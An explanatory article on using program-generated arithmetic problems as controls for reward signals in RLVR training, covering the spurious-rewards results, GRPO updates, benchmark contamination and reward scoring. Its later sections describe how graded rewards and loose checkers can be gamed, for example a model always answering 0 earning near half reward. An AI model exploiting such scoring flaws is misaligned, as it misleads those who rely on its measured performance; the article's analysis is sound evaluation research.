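# Synthetic arithmetic problems as controls for reward signals in language model reinforcement learning

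## Why reward experiments in maths need a control

Synthetic arithmetic problems are calculations that a computer program both writes and solves. Researchers use them as a control in experiments on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a language model produces answers and receives a numerical reward for each. A typical experiment trains copies of one model on the same generated problems under different rewards. One copy earns points for right answers, another at random, and a third for wrong answers. If only the first copy improves, the improvement came from the reward's information about correctness. If the others also improve, something other than that information is causing improvement, and a higher score under correct rewards is weaker evidence that the model learned anything from them.

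The problems have to be new because the model may have been trained on existing ones. Language models are trained on more text than anyone can read through, including many published maths problems with their solutions. A problem newly generated by a program is very unlikely to be among them.

Interest in such controls grew out of an odd result from June 2025. A group centred on the University of Washington found that a popular open model improved at maths almost as much when trained with random rewards as with correct ones.

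### From pretraining to verifiable rewards

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model processes a very large body of text and adjusts its internal weights to predict each token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. Many developers add a late stage called mid-training, which uses a smaller and more carefully chosen mixture. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes both stages for the open model OLMo-2, which was trained first on a broad corpus of mostly web data and then on a curated mixture of high-quality and task-focused material.

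Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given a maths problem, it may solve the problem or write another in the same style. An instruct model has been trained further on requests and replies in a fixed dialogue template. Base models never saw this template in pretraining, so using it can affect their test scores. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 base models scored much worse on maths when the questions were put in the official template.

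Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can start from either kind of model. The model writes a response, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference, and the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) traces the term to the Tülu 3 training recipe and the method's popularity to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Much of the appeal is that nobody has to grade answers by hand or train a second model to imitate a grader.

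In maths the program usually checks only the final answer. A response with sound working and a slip in the last line earns 0, while one that reaches the right number through faulty steps or recall earns 1. RLVR therefore cannot by itself separate reasoning from memory, and neither can a benchmark that uses the same kind of check.

### One GRPO update

Most of the experiments on spurious rewards use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an RLVR algorithm that scores each response against others to the same question. The model samples a group of G responses, the checker gives response i a reward r_i, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

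$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If the first and third responses in a group of four are right, the rewards are (1, 0, 1, 0). Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are (1, −1, 1, −1). The update raises the probability of the first and third responses and lowers the probability of the other two. Every token in a response has the same advantage, so the decisive step in a right answer gets the same credit as an irrelevant remark.

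If only the first response is right, the rewards (1, 0, 0, 0) give advantages of about (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), so the update reinforces the rare success more strongly. If all four rewards are equal, whether the responses are all right or all wrong, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is 0 and the group produces no update. (The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to the divisor.) Under correct rewards, a problem therefore contributes to training only while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails.

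GRPO also limits how far one batch of responses can move the model. Training software commonly makes several updates on a batch before it samples a new one, and after the first update the model already differs from the version that wrote the responses. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability under that old version. For each token, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, set it out, GRPO maximises

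$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer end of the range. This is the clipping rule. In words: once a token in a favoured response has gained a set fraction of its old probability, a further rise brings no benefit, and once a token in a disfavoured response has lost that fraction, a further fall brings none.

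If ε is 0.2 and a token's old probability was 0.5, a positive advantage gives an incentive to raise the probability only as far as 0.6, and a negative advantage gives an incentive to lower it only as far as 0.4. Because the formula takes a minimum, clipping removes only the incentive to move further in the direction the advantage favours. If the advantage is negative but the probability has drifted up to 0.65, the unclipped term is the smaller of the two, so the incentive to lower the probability remains. Updates for other tokens change the same weights, so they can still move a probability past these limits.

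A model that scores higher after GRPO need not be able to solve anything new. The algorithm works on responses that the model already produces, and it can raise the score by making a right answer that used to turn up occasionally turn up nearly always. Researchers therefore often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independently right with probability p, then

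$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

For p = 0.1 and k = 16, this probability is 0.81. A model whose single-answer accuracy on such a problem rises from 10 to 60 per cent during training is still less likely to solve it in one try than the starting model was in sixteen. Wu and colleagues treat the starting model's pass@16 as a plausible upper bound on what it could already do. They are right to say "plausible", because the figure rises with k and includes lucky guesses.

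### Gains from rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had specialised for maths. They used GRPO with sixteen responses per problem, took the training problems from a public collection called DeepScaleR, and changed only the reward rule between runs. They tested the model on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems from algebra, calculus, number theory and other fields. It scored 49.4 per cent before training. Its gains after 300 training steps were as follows.

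| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the starting model gave most often in 64 samples | 27.1 |
| Majority-incorrect | The same, on problems where that answer is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any non-empty answer box, whatever is in it | 13.8 |

Shao and colleagues call a reward spurious when it has little, no or negative correlation with correctness, and the rewards in the last three rows of the table all fit this definition. Two of them are easy to explain in part. A format reward teaches the model to put its answer where the checker can extract it. Shao and colleagues suggest that the majority-incorrect reward reinforces mostly sound working, because many of the wrong answers are close to the true value. They add that a response can match a wrong answer only if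 the checker can extract an answer from it, so this is partly a format reward too.

The gains from random rewards are harder to explain. When a fairly good model is rewarded at random, most of the rewarded responses are correct, but so are most of the penalised ones. Under the advantage formula, the positive and negative advantages for each response cancel on average over many coin tosses, so the model can't be improving just because most of its rewards go to correct answers. The researchers also varied the probability of reward. Accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points at probabilities of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and even 0.001, but it did not change at 0, where all rewards are equal and every advantage is therefore zero.

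Other models behaved differently. Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's general-purpose model of the same size, improved clearly under every reward except the random one. Two versions of OLMo-2 changed little under spurious rewards and improved substantially only under correct ones, while models from Meta's Llama 3 family improved little or got worse. Some models that had already been through reinforcement learning, including Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, hardly changed under any reward, even the correct one. The researchers conjecture that these models had reached a plateau. Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and saw the same pattern. Random and majority-incorrect rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, but either had no effect on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct or harmed it.

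Another result suggested that new problems were needed. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) publishes new questions each year. On the 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points from correct rewards, 10.3 from format rewards and 10.2 each from random and majority-incorrect rewards. On the 2025 questions, which appeared after the release of every model in the study, the gain from spurious rewards largely vanished. Rewards other than the correct one changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, while correct rewards kept a clear advantage.

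That comparison already works as a weak control. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, and Shao and colleagues warn that differences of less than about two points may not be meaningful. Scores and gains were also lower on the 2025 set across all models and rewards, so the spurious gains may have vanished either because the questions were new to the model or because they were too hard for it.

### The habit of reasoning in code

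The researchers' explanation starts from how Qwen2.5-Math-7B behaved before any reinforcement learning. In 65 per cent of its MATH-500 responses, it wrote Python code, which it could not run, and then wrote out the output it predicted. These responses were right 60.9 per cent of the time. Responses without code were right only 28 or 35 per cent of the time; the paper gives both figures.

Under spurious rewards, the share of responses with code rose above 90 per cent, and accuracy rose with it. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3 per cent of the model's gain came from problems on which it had switched from plain language to code. On this account, training strengthened the model's existing habit of writing code but taught it nothing about mathematics. For this model, the habit happened to go with right answers.

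The same explanation fits the models that did not improve. Llama models and the OLMo-2 base model wrote no code, so training had no such habit to strengthen. An instruction-tuned OLMo-2 wrote code in 98 per cent of its responses. Only 21 per cent of those responses were correct, compared with 40 per cent of those without code, so writing more code would not help that model.

Shao and colleagues tested the idea by forcing each response to open with a sentence announcing a solution in Python. With no training at all, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent, while Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's fell from 36.8 to 15.2 per cent. When they instead trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B but withheld the reward from any response that mentioned Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the majority-incorrect reward kept its full gain on MATH-500. Code is therefore one of several useful habits. Another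 is avoiding repetition, since the model's score also rose when the researchers rewarded it only for not repeating itself.

With correct rewards, by contrast, the model used code more often at first, then less as its accuracy in plain language improved. The researchers interpreted this as a sign that the model was learning something real in this case. The evidence is suggestive and comes from a single model.

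None of this settles how random rewards can strengthen a model's existing behaviour when the updates they produce average to zero. In June 2025, Shao and colleagues conjectured that the clipping rule was responsible and left the exact mechanism to later work. In their February 2026 revision, they moved clipping into the abstract as their explanation, which Chen and colleagues dispute.

### A doubtful starting point

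The starting score of 49.4 per cent may explain part of the puzzle. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores reported in seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for language models, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. Most of the papers reported starting scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the untrained one does under a proper evaluation. In those cases, a better prompt, better sampling settings or a better answer parser would have achieved as much as the training.

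The appendix to *Spurious Rewards* supports the complaint. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored between 49.4 and 68.8 per cent on MATH-500, depending on the prompt. The highest score came from a prompt of Latin placeholder text, which added 19.4 points, about as much as training with random rewards did.

This makes the headline gain much less impressive. It is still unclear what ability the model had but did not show when it scored 49.4 per cent, which either nonsense or noise could bring out.

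### Contamination or strength

The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new methods on several model families and including runs with spurious rewards as diagnostic controls. This is only a partial control, because it varies the reward but doesn't establish whether the model had already seen the test. Wu and colleagues frame that open question as a choice between two hypotheses.

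One reason is contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. Contamination is hard to avoid because developers gather text from the whole web, some public code repositories store benchmark problems with their official solutions, and nobody can reliably remove every copy from trillions of tokens. A contaminated model may still score poorly at first, for instance because it rambles or puts a memorised answer in the wrong place. Training with any reward might then move the model towards the expected format, so that it gives the memorised answer correctly. MATH-500 is a plausible case, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the benchmark's problems word for word when given the first 60 per cent of the text.

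The rival hypothesis is that the model was already strong at maths. On this view, it learned working methods in pretraining but used them inconsistently, and even noisy updates made it use them more. Shao and colleagues propose a specific version, in which the method is the model's habit of writing code. In support, they report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in benchmark problems, which a model that had only memorised the answers could not do.

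Llama's failure to gain from random rewards fits either hypothesis, because Llama is weaker at maths than Qwen and also shows far fewer signs of having memorised the test. Comparing results on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 has the same problem, since AIME 2025 is both newer and harder for these models. Separating the hypotheses requires a test that rules out recall and keeps the difficulty within the model's reach. Problems newly generated by a program for the experiment can meet both conditions.

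The two hypotheses predict different results on fresh problems. If contamination produced the gains, random and wrong rewards should stop helping, because the model has no memorised answers to recall, while correct rewards can still help because they carry information. If the model's strength in maths produced the gains, random rewards should still help, because a sound method works as well on new problems as on old ones.

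Neither result on fresh problems would settle whether contamination explains the gains from random rewards. If random rewards do nothing on fresh problems, contamination is the natural reading, but the new problems may have failed to trigger the habit that helped before. Shao and colleagues noticed that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped reasoning in code when they retold a familiar problem as a different story, and a bare arithmetic expression is even less like a competition problem. If random rewards do help on fresh problems, such gains don't require contamination, though it may still account for much of the improvement on MATH-500.

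Both hypotheses can also be partly true of the same model. From a web page with a benchmark problem and its worked solution, a model can learn both the answer and the method. Some of the 21.4 points could therefore come from recalled answers and some from better habits, and an experiment on fresh problems measures only the gain from better habits.

Researchers have since found support for each side. Wu and colleagues ran the test on generated arithmetic, found that only correct rewards gave steady gains, and concluded that contamination was the main cause. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) pursues the same explanation by searching for the model layers through which spurious rewards might activate memorised answers. It treats a problem as leaked if the model fails it before RLVR and solves it afterwards, but this criterion alone cannot distinguish a recalled answer from a method that training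 brought out. Chen and colleagues, however, report gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model, and argue that contamination cannot be the whole explanation. Mao and colleagues obtained such gains on synthetic problems, where there should be no answer to recall.

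## Generating problems whose answers cannot have been memorised

Researchers can partly test whether a model has memorised a benchmark. Wu and colleagues gave a model the first 40, 60 or 80 per cent of a problem's text and let it continue. They checked whether it reproduced the missing text exactly and whether its continuation contained the right answer. A model that has never seen the problem should rarely do either, since the missing part often contains the question itself.

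One MATH-500 problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of the problem, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and then solved it correctly. Llama3.1-8B continued with a different question, about the divisors of a number.

The table shows percentage results on six benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model with the large gains from random rewards. The researchers used greedy decoding and no chat template.

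| Benchmark (number of problems) | Text restored exactly from 60% | Answer right from full text | Answer right from 60% | Answer right from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 41.2 |
| AMC (83) | 42.2 | 53.0 | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath (272) | 0.4 | 14.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| LiveMathBench (100) | 0.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

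Given 60 per cent of the text of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B restored the rest in 54.6 per cent of cases and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8 per cent. Given the same share of each problem in the May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which was compiled after the release of the Qwen2.5 models, neither model restored any.

The AIME results support the same conclusion. On the 2024 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave four right answers out of 30 whether it had the full text or only the first 40 per cent. On the 2025 questions, it gave five right answers from the full text and none from the first 60 per cent. These counts are small, but averages over 16 sampled answers are similar. Cutting the text to 40 per cent lowered accuracy from 18.3 to 14.2 per cent on the 2024 questions, and from 6.9 per cent to zero on the 2025 ones. It is hard to see how the model could have answered the shortened 2024 questions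 this well without having seen some of them before.

The comparison of answers between models is much less convincing. Wu and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answers 53.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given only 60 per cent of the text, while Llama3.1-8B answers 2.4 per cent. But with the complete problems and otherwise the same setting, Llama3.1-8B answers only 1.6 per cent. It does no worse with part of the problem missing, so its low score is not evidence of whether it has memorised the problems.

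Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a better comparison because it can solve the problems. It answers 43.6 per cent of them correctly from the full text and 15.0 per cent from 60 per cent of the text, so it keeps about a third of its accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps about three quarters, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct falls from 83.6 to 31.8 per cent, keeping 38 per cent of its accuracy, only slightly more than the Llama model.

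The evidence for contamination therefore rests mainly on the restored text, though failing to restore a problem is weaker evidence against contamination than restoring it is for contamination. Training after pretraining can hide what a model has memorised. Qwen3-14B-Base, from Alibaba's next generation of models, restored 43.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems from 60 per cent of their text, while the post-trained Qwen3-14B restored only 7.4 per cent. A model might also have learned an answer from a reworded or translated copy, which would not help it restore the benchmark's wording. Some endings, however, are easy to guess. From 80 per cent of the text, both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B restored 5 per cent of LiveMathBench.

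### The RandomCalculation generator

Generating new problems avoids having to prove that an old benchmark was absent from a model's training data. Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions that a program generates and evaluates.

The program starts from atoms, which are the integers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To make an expression of i steps, it takes one expression of j steps and another of i − 1 − j steps, puts them in random order and joins them with a random operator (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division). The operator adds the remaining step. An expression of i steps therefore contains i + 1 atoms.

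Wu and colleagues made 20 sets in this way, one for each length from 1 to 20 steps, with 1,000 problems in each. Every problem opens with the same instruction, which asks the model to work step by step and put the final value in an answer box. One of their five-step problems is

$$45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2$$

Working from the innermost bracket outwards gives the following.

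| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76/4 ÷ 19/5, or 19 ÷ 3.8 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 − 35³, or 5 − 42,875 | −42,870 |
| 3 | 94/6 ÷ (−42,870) | −0.00036544592 |
| 4 | 45² − (−0.00036544592) | 2025.00036544592 |
| 5 | 2025.00036544592 + 81² | 8586.00036544592 |

The step count excludes the calculations inside the atoms. This expression has three fractions, two squares and a cube, which the model has to evaluate or simplify away. Working it out by hand would take eleven calculations, whereas a "five-step" problem with only integers as atoms would take five. Problems in the same set can therefore differ considerably in difficulty.

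The problems can also differ in how much each step matters. The first three steps of the example produce a number so small that a model could ignore the middle term, answer 8586 and be wrong by less than 0.0004. An exact-match checker would reject that answer, but the graded reward that Wu and colleagues use gives it almost full marks.

Their ten-step example is less lopsided:

$$\frac{94}{2}+\left(\frac{73^2\cdot(62-10)}{\left(\frac{65}{9}+47\right)\Big/\left(\frac{\frac{49}{7}\cdot 81}{62^2}\right)}\right)\cdot\left(\frac{41}{6}+\frac{12}{7}\right)$$

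The expression has eleven atoms and ten operators joining them. The large bracket comes to about 753.83 and the last one to about 8.55, and adding 47 to their product gives the published answer, 6490.4222. A mistake in almost any part would visibly change the answer.

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix does not quite produce these sets. For each length i, it runs j from 0 up to i/2, rounded up. At i = 1, this includes j = 1, which requires a one-step expression before the program has made any. Stopping at (i − 1)/2, rounded down, fixes this and covers each way of dividing the steps once. The printed loop also makes only one expression for each value of j, which gives four expressions of five steps and six of ten steps, so a program would have to repeat the loop many times to reach 1,000. The pseudocode also lacks a guard against division by zero, even though 0 is one of the integers.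 The code that Wu and colleagues released is a better starting point for rebuilding the sets than the printed version, which is best read as a sketch.

The printed method builds long expressions from stored pools of shorter ones, so different problems can share large pieces. Suppose a third of 1,000 five-step problems consist of one atom joined to a four-step expression, and the program draws these four-step expressions at random from a pool of 1,000. About 55 pairs of problems would then share their entire four-step part, and some of those pairs would be split between the training and test sets. The test problems would therefore be less independent of the training problems than they look, although this would not bring back contamination from pretraining. Building each expression from new atoms would avoid the overlap.

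### Word problems from templates

Unlike a bare expression, a word problem requires a model to work out which operations to perform. The simplest way to generate word problems is to write a story with gaps and a formula for the answer. For example, a template might describe someone who has *a* boxes of *b* pencils and gives *c* pencils away, leaving *ab* − *c*. If a program fills in 6, 12 and 15, the answer is 57.

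Mao and colleagues use synthetic arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. They prompt the model to show its reasoning and put a number on a final line with a fixed marker. Their reported single-run scores are all multiples of half a percentage point, which fits a test set of 200 problems.

A practical advantage of templates over RandomCalculation is that number ranges can be chosen to always give whole-number answers, so a simple right-or-wrong reward works. Templates can also produce problems easy enough for a weak model. Mao and colleagues needed such problems because they tested OLMo-2 at many points during its pretraining, including early ones when it could solve almost nothing.

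The drawback of templates is that they produce repetitive problems. If the same templates supply the training and test problems, a model can learn that a story about boxes of pencils calls for a multiplication followed by a subtraction. It can then solve new versions without working out the steps from the text, even though the answers are new. Holding back whole templates for the test removes this shortcut, though similar stories may still have appeared in the model's pretraining or mid-training data.

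### Libraries of generators

Researchers who want more variety can use *Reasoning Gym* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of over 100 problem generators with matching checkers. It covers algebra, arithmetic, geometry, logic, graphs and games, among other areas. Users can adjust each generator's settings. Some settings control difficulty, such as the degree of a polynomial or the length of a word. Others change the problem's structure, such as its number of dimensions, or only its presentation, such as variable names and number formats.

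The presentation settings are useful in a reward control. All RandomCalculation problems use the same instruction and notation, so a model can improve partly by getting used to them. If a gain disappears when the wording changes but the calculation stays the same, the model had probably adapted to the format.

*RLVE* (2025), which describes another collection of this kind, gives a compact definition of what such a library contains. An environment consists of an input template I, a problem generator P and a verifier R:

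$$E=(I,\mathcal{P},R)$$

Each environment also has a difficulty level d, a whole number from 0 upwards, which affects the problems that P produces. In a sorting task, for instance, a larger d gives a longer list. In RandomCalculation, I is a fixed instruction, P is the recursive program, d is the number of steps and R is the graded scoring rule. A reward control keeps I, P and d the same and replaces R, for example with a coin toss.

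Under this definition, "harder" means different things in different tasks. A difficulty of 5 might mean five operations in one environment and a five-item list in another. Stojanovski and colleagues found that how much performance changed between their easy and hard settings depended heavily on the type of task. They report that the performance of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, fell by 25.6 per cent on algorithmic problems, 33.8 per cent on graphs and 71.9 per cent on code. Researchers therefore have to set the level separately for each model and task, by measuring the untrained model's accuracy.

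### Choosing the difficulty

Difficulty decides how often a right-or-wrong reward gives GRPO a mixed group to learn from, with both right and wrong answers. If each of G responses is independently right with probability p, the chance of a mixed group is

$$1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

If each attempt at a problem has probability p of being correct, a group of 16 attempts will almost certainly contain both correct and incorrect answers when p is 0.5. The chance of such a mixed group falls to 33 per cent when p is 0.025, and to 1.6 per cent when p is 0.001. Very easy problems are also wasteful, because only 15 per cent of groups are mixed when p is 0.99.

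Random rewards don't have this limit. Sixteen fair coin tosses almost never come out all the same, so a model trained on random rewards gets an update from nearly every group, however hard the problem. On problems that are far too hard, the experiment would compare a model that hardly changes with one that keeps receiving random updates. If neither improved, the result would be weak evidence about contamination, because even informative rewards could not have worked.

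Problems that are too easy also make it hard to detect a difference between correct and random rewards. In one test by Stojanovski and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 89.7 per cent on an arithmetic task before any training, so no reward could have added more than 10.3 points.

Before choosing their five-step and ten-step sets for training, Wu and colleagues measured the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy at every length. With the chat template, accuracy fell gradually as the number of steps grew. Without it, accuracy peaked at three steps and then declined. They take the decline as a sign that the models had not memorised the problems. This is reasonable but weak evidence, since longer calculations offer more chances for error in any case. The problems are newer than the models, which is a much better reason to rule out recall.

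Using two lengths also makes the results easier to interpret. If random rewards seemed to help on five-step problems but had no effect on ten-step ones, the difference might be due to difficulty but could hardly be due to contamination, since neither set could have leaked.

### Duplicates and the limits of freshness

A newly generated problem is not always a new problem. Using only the integers from 0 to 100, there are 101 × 4 × 101 = 40,804 possible one-step expressions, many of which must appear somewhere in a large body of web text. For five steps, a single arrangement of brackets already allows

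$$101^6\times 4^5\approx 10^{15}$$

expressions, before counting fractions, squares or cubes. The five-step and ten-step sets are fresh in any practical sense. The one-step set is not, or at least not reliably.

The same count shows how often a generator will repeat itself. If it draws n problems from M equally likely ones, the expected number of identical pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2M}$$

For 1,000 one-step integer expressions, this comes to about 12 pairs, and for five steps it is practically zero. Templates can also run out of new problems quickly. A template with three gaps, each filled by a whole number from 2 to 20, has only 6,859 versions.

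Stojanovski and colleagues claim that their method ensures that no two generated problems are identical, but this can't be true of every setting. One of their experiments trains a model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words. There are only 17,576 three-letter strings, and far fewer three-letter words, so a long enough run has to repeat some. Random generation makes duplicates unlikely when there are many possible problems, but only an explicit check excludes them.

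The check for duplicates should compare more than the text of the problems. RandomCalculation's generator puts the two sides of an operator in random order, so it can produce both 12 + 35² and 35² + 12, which are the same sum written differently. Comparing computed answers catches most such pairs when the answers are long decimals. When the answers are small whole numbers, unrelated problems will often share one, so the program has to rewrite each expression in a standard order and compare the expressions instead.

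A model released after a set of problems is published may have trained on it, so each new model needs a new batch from the generator. RandomCalculation's published problems are a safe test for Qwen2.5, which came out before them, but a less safe one for later models.

### Splitting the problems

Even newly generated problems need separate training and test sets, because a model trained with correct rewards may see each training problem many times and could learn some of the answers from the reward itself. Wu and colleagues split each of their two training sets into 700 problems for training and 300 for validation.

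The size of the test set limits what the experiment can detect. For a model that is right half the time, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 7 percentage points with 50 problems, 3.5 with 200, 2.9 with 300 and 0.7 with 5,000. A benchmark like AIME supplies only 30 questions a year, but a generator can easily supply thousands. Nearly all the computation goes into running the model on them, so test sets of a few hundred generated problems are smaller than they need to be. More test problems do not make up for too few training runs, however, because two runs with different coin tosses can produce very different results.

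### New instances and new skills

A good score on held-out problems means different things depending on what the researchers held out. In RandomCalculation, the test problems have the same form and length as the training problems but different numbers, operators and brackets. A model that solves them hasn't recalled the final answers, but it may use much else that it has memorised. It has very probably seen 45² = 2025 in pretraining, where it also learned how to multiply and which operations come first.

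Newly generated problems are enough to test for contamination, since the model has no stored answers to them, but they cannot show that correct rewards taught it a new skill. Wu and colleagues interpret Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gains from correct rewards as the model extending its already accurate single-step arithmetic to longer calculations. If so, the model became more reliable at doing many steps in a row. Whether that counts as a new skill depends partly on the definition. Training on five-step expressions and testing on ten-step ones would at least show whether the improvement extends beyond the training length.

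Stojanovski and colleagues held out whole tasks, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from one category and testing it on another task from the same category, with 50 problems and three runs. Accuracy rose from 5.0 to 16.7 per cent in algebra, from 89.7 to 96.0 per cent in arithmetic, and from zero to 3.3 per cent in games. They suggest the games result shows that training created entirely new reasoning abilities, but this is weak evidence, since 3.3 per cent of 50 problems is fewer than two.

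In their tests across categories, a model trained only on algorithmic tasks improved from 23.8 to 52.9 per cent in algebra, which it had not practised. This rules out practice on the test task as the cause. The model may have learned a general way of working from the algorithmic tasks, or training may have brought out algebra that it already knew. New tasks alone cannot separate these two explanations. A run with random rewards on the same algorithmic problems would have been a useful comparison, but all these runs rewarded correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format.

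## Scoring the answers

A generator supplies the right answer to every problem, but a reward control also needs a rule for scoring the model's responses. Researchers apply such a rule during both training and testing, and a poor rule can make better formatting or shorter answers look like better arithmetic.

### Exact match and long decimals

The simplest comparison is exact match, which gives 1 if the two answers are identical and 0 otherwise. This works for whole-number answers but not for RandomCalculation. The answer to its five-step example is 8586.00036544592, and a model that calculates in text will almost never reproduce all 15 digits because it rounds its intermediate results. The reference answer is also rounded, because the true value, 8586 + 47/128,610, has an infinite decimal expansion. A model that gave this exact fraction would be scored 0.

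Under GRPO, a group of responses that all score 0 produces no update. If one response in a group of 16 happens to match, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9. A run would then have long stretches without learning and a few very strong updates. Similarly, Wu and colleagues rejected right-or-wrong scoring because the model would rarely receive a positive reward, which makes training unstable and prone to diverge.

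### The graded reward

They use a reward between 0 and 1 that falls as the error grows. If *a* is the model's answer, *b* the reference and δ a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward is

$$r = 1-0.5\min\big(|a-b|,\,1\big)-0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\delta},\,1\right)$$

The first penalty depends on the absolute error and the second on the error relative to the size of the reference. Each can take away at most half of the reward. For *b* = 8586.00036544592, the formula gives the following.

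| Model's answer | Absolute penalty | Relative penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8586 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 | 0.9998 |
| 8586.5 | 0.2498 | 0.0000 | 0.7502 |
| 8587 | 0.4998 | 0.0001 | 0.5001 |
| 8600 | 0.5000 | 0.0008 | 0.4992 |
| 9000 | 0.5000 | 0.0241 | 0.4759 |
| 4293 | 0.5000 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 | 0.0000 |

The absolute penalty reaches its maximum once the answer is off by 1, however large the reference is. When the reference is large, the model therefore gets about half the reward for an answer of roughly the right size, and the other half only if the answer is within 1 of the reference. For example, a guess of 9000 gets nearly as much reward as a guess of 8587.

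Leaving out a small term barely lowers the score. A model that omits the middle term of the five-step example and answers 8586 loses only 0.0002. Larger omissions also lower the score little once the answer is off by more than 1. In the ten-step example, whose answer is 6490.4222, a model that doesn't add 94/2 is off by 47 and still scores 0.496.

The scoring has the opposite weakness when the reference answer is near zero. If the reference is 0.01, an answer of 0 receives the full relative penalty but an absolute penalty of only 0.005, so it earns 0.495. A model that always answered 0 would get almost half the reward on such problems.

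GRPO can also magnify tiny differences in the graded reward. Suppose four responses to the five-step example give 8600, 8601, 8602 and 8603. Their rewards differ by less than 0.0002, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns them into advantages of about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The update is then as strong as one that separates right answers from wrong ones, unless the constant in the divisor is large enough to damp it. Among answers this far off, being slightly closer to the reference may reflect either better arithmetic or luck.

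### Mean reward and accuracy

These properties make a curve of mean reward hard to interpret. A model that gets half its problems exactly right and answers the rest with wild guesses that earn no reward has a mean reward of 0.5. A model that is off by 1 per cent on every large answer gets none of them right but has a mean reward of 0.495.

A high mean does guarantee something. Any answer that is off by 1 or more earns at most 0.5, so if *f* is the share of answers within one unit of the reference, the mean reward *m* cannot exceed *f* + 0.5(1 − *f*). Rearranged, this gives

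$$f\ge 2m-1$$

A mean reward of 0.8 requires at least 60 per cent of the answers to be within one unit. A mean of 0.5 or below is possible even if no answers are that close, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 could come entirely from answers getting closer to the right size.

Wu and colleagues' training curves for RandomCalculation show reward, not accuracy. Since a reward of exactly 1 is practically out of reach, they replace pass@16 with Max@16, the highest reward among 16 samples from the untrained model. They sometimes treat reward and accuracy as the same, for example when they describe a fall in Llama's reward as a fall in accuracy. The curves are good evidence of whether answers moved closer to the reference, but counting the correct answers would require scoring the same responses again with a right-or-wrong rule.

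### Right or wrong within a tolerance

Mao and colleagues count an answer to their synthetic word problems as correct if it is within 10⁻⁶ of the reference. When the reference is 57, this rule accepts 57 and 57.0 but rejects 58 and 56.99. Close answers earn no partial credit, so the mean reward equals accuracy.

The same tolerance would be very strict on RandomCalculation. For the five-step example, it accepts 8586.000365 but rejects 8586.00037. A looser tolerance creates a different problem, because a correct calculation rounded to two decimal places gives 8586.00, which is also the result of adding 45² and 81² and skipping the other four steps. Comparing final answers can't distinguish the two methods. The generator has to prevent this by discarding expressions in which a whole branch barely affects the result, or by keeping only those with whole-number or short fractional answers.

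Relative tolerances can also let wrong answers through. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of maths checkers in which one checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more. A relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand has exactly this effect. Such a checker would accept many ordinary arithmetic mistakes in long products of whole numbers.
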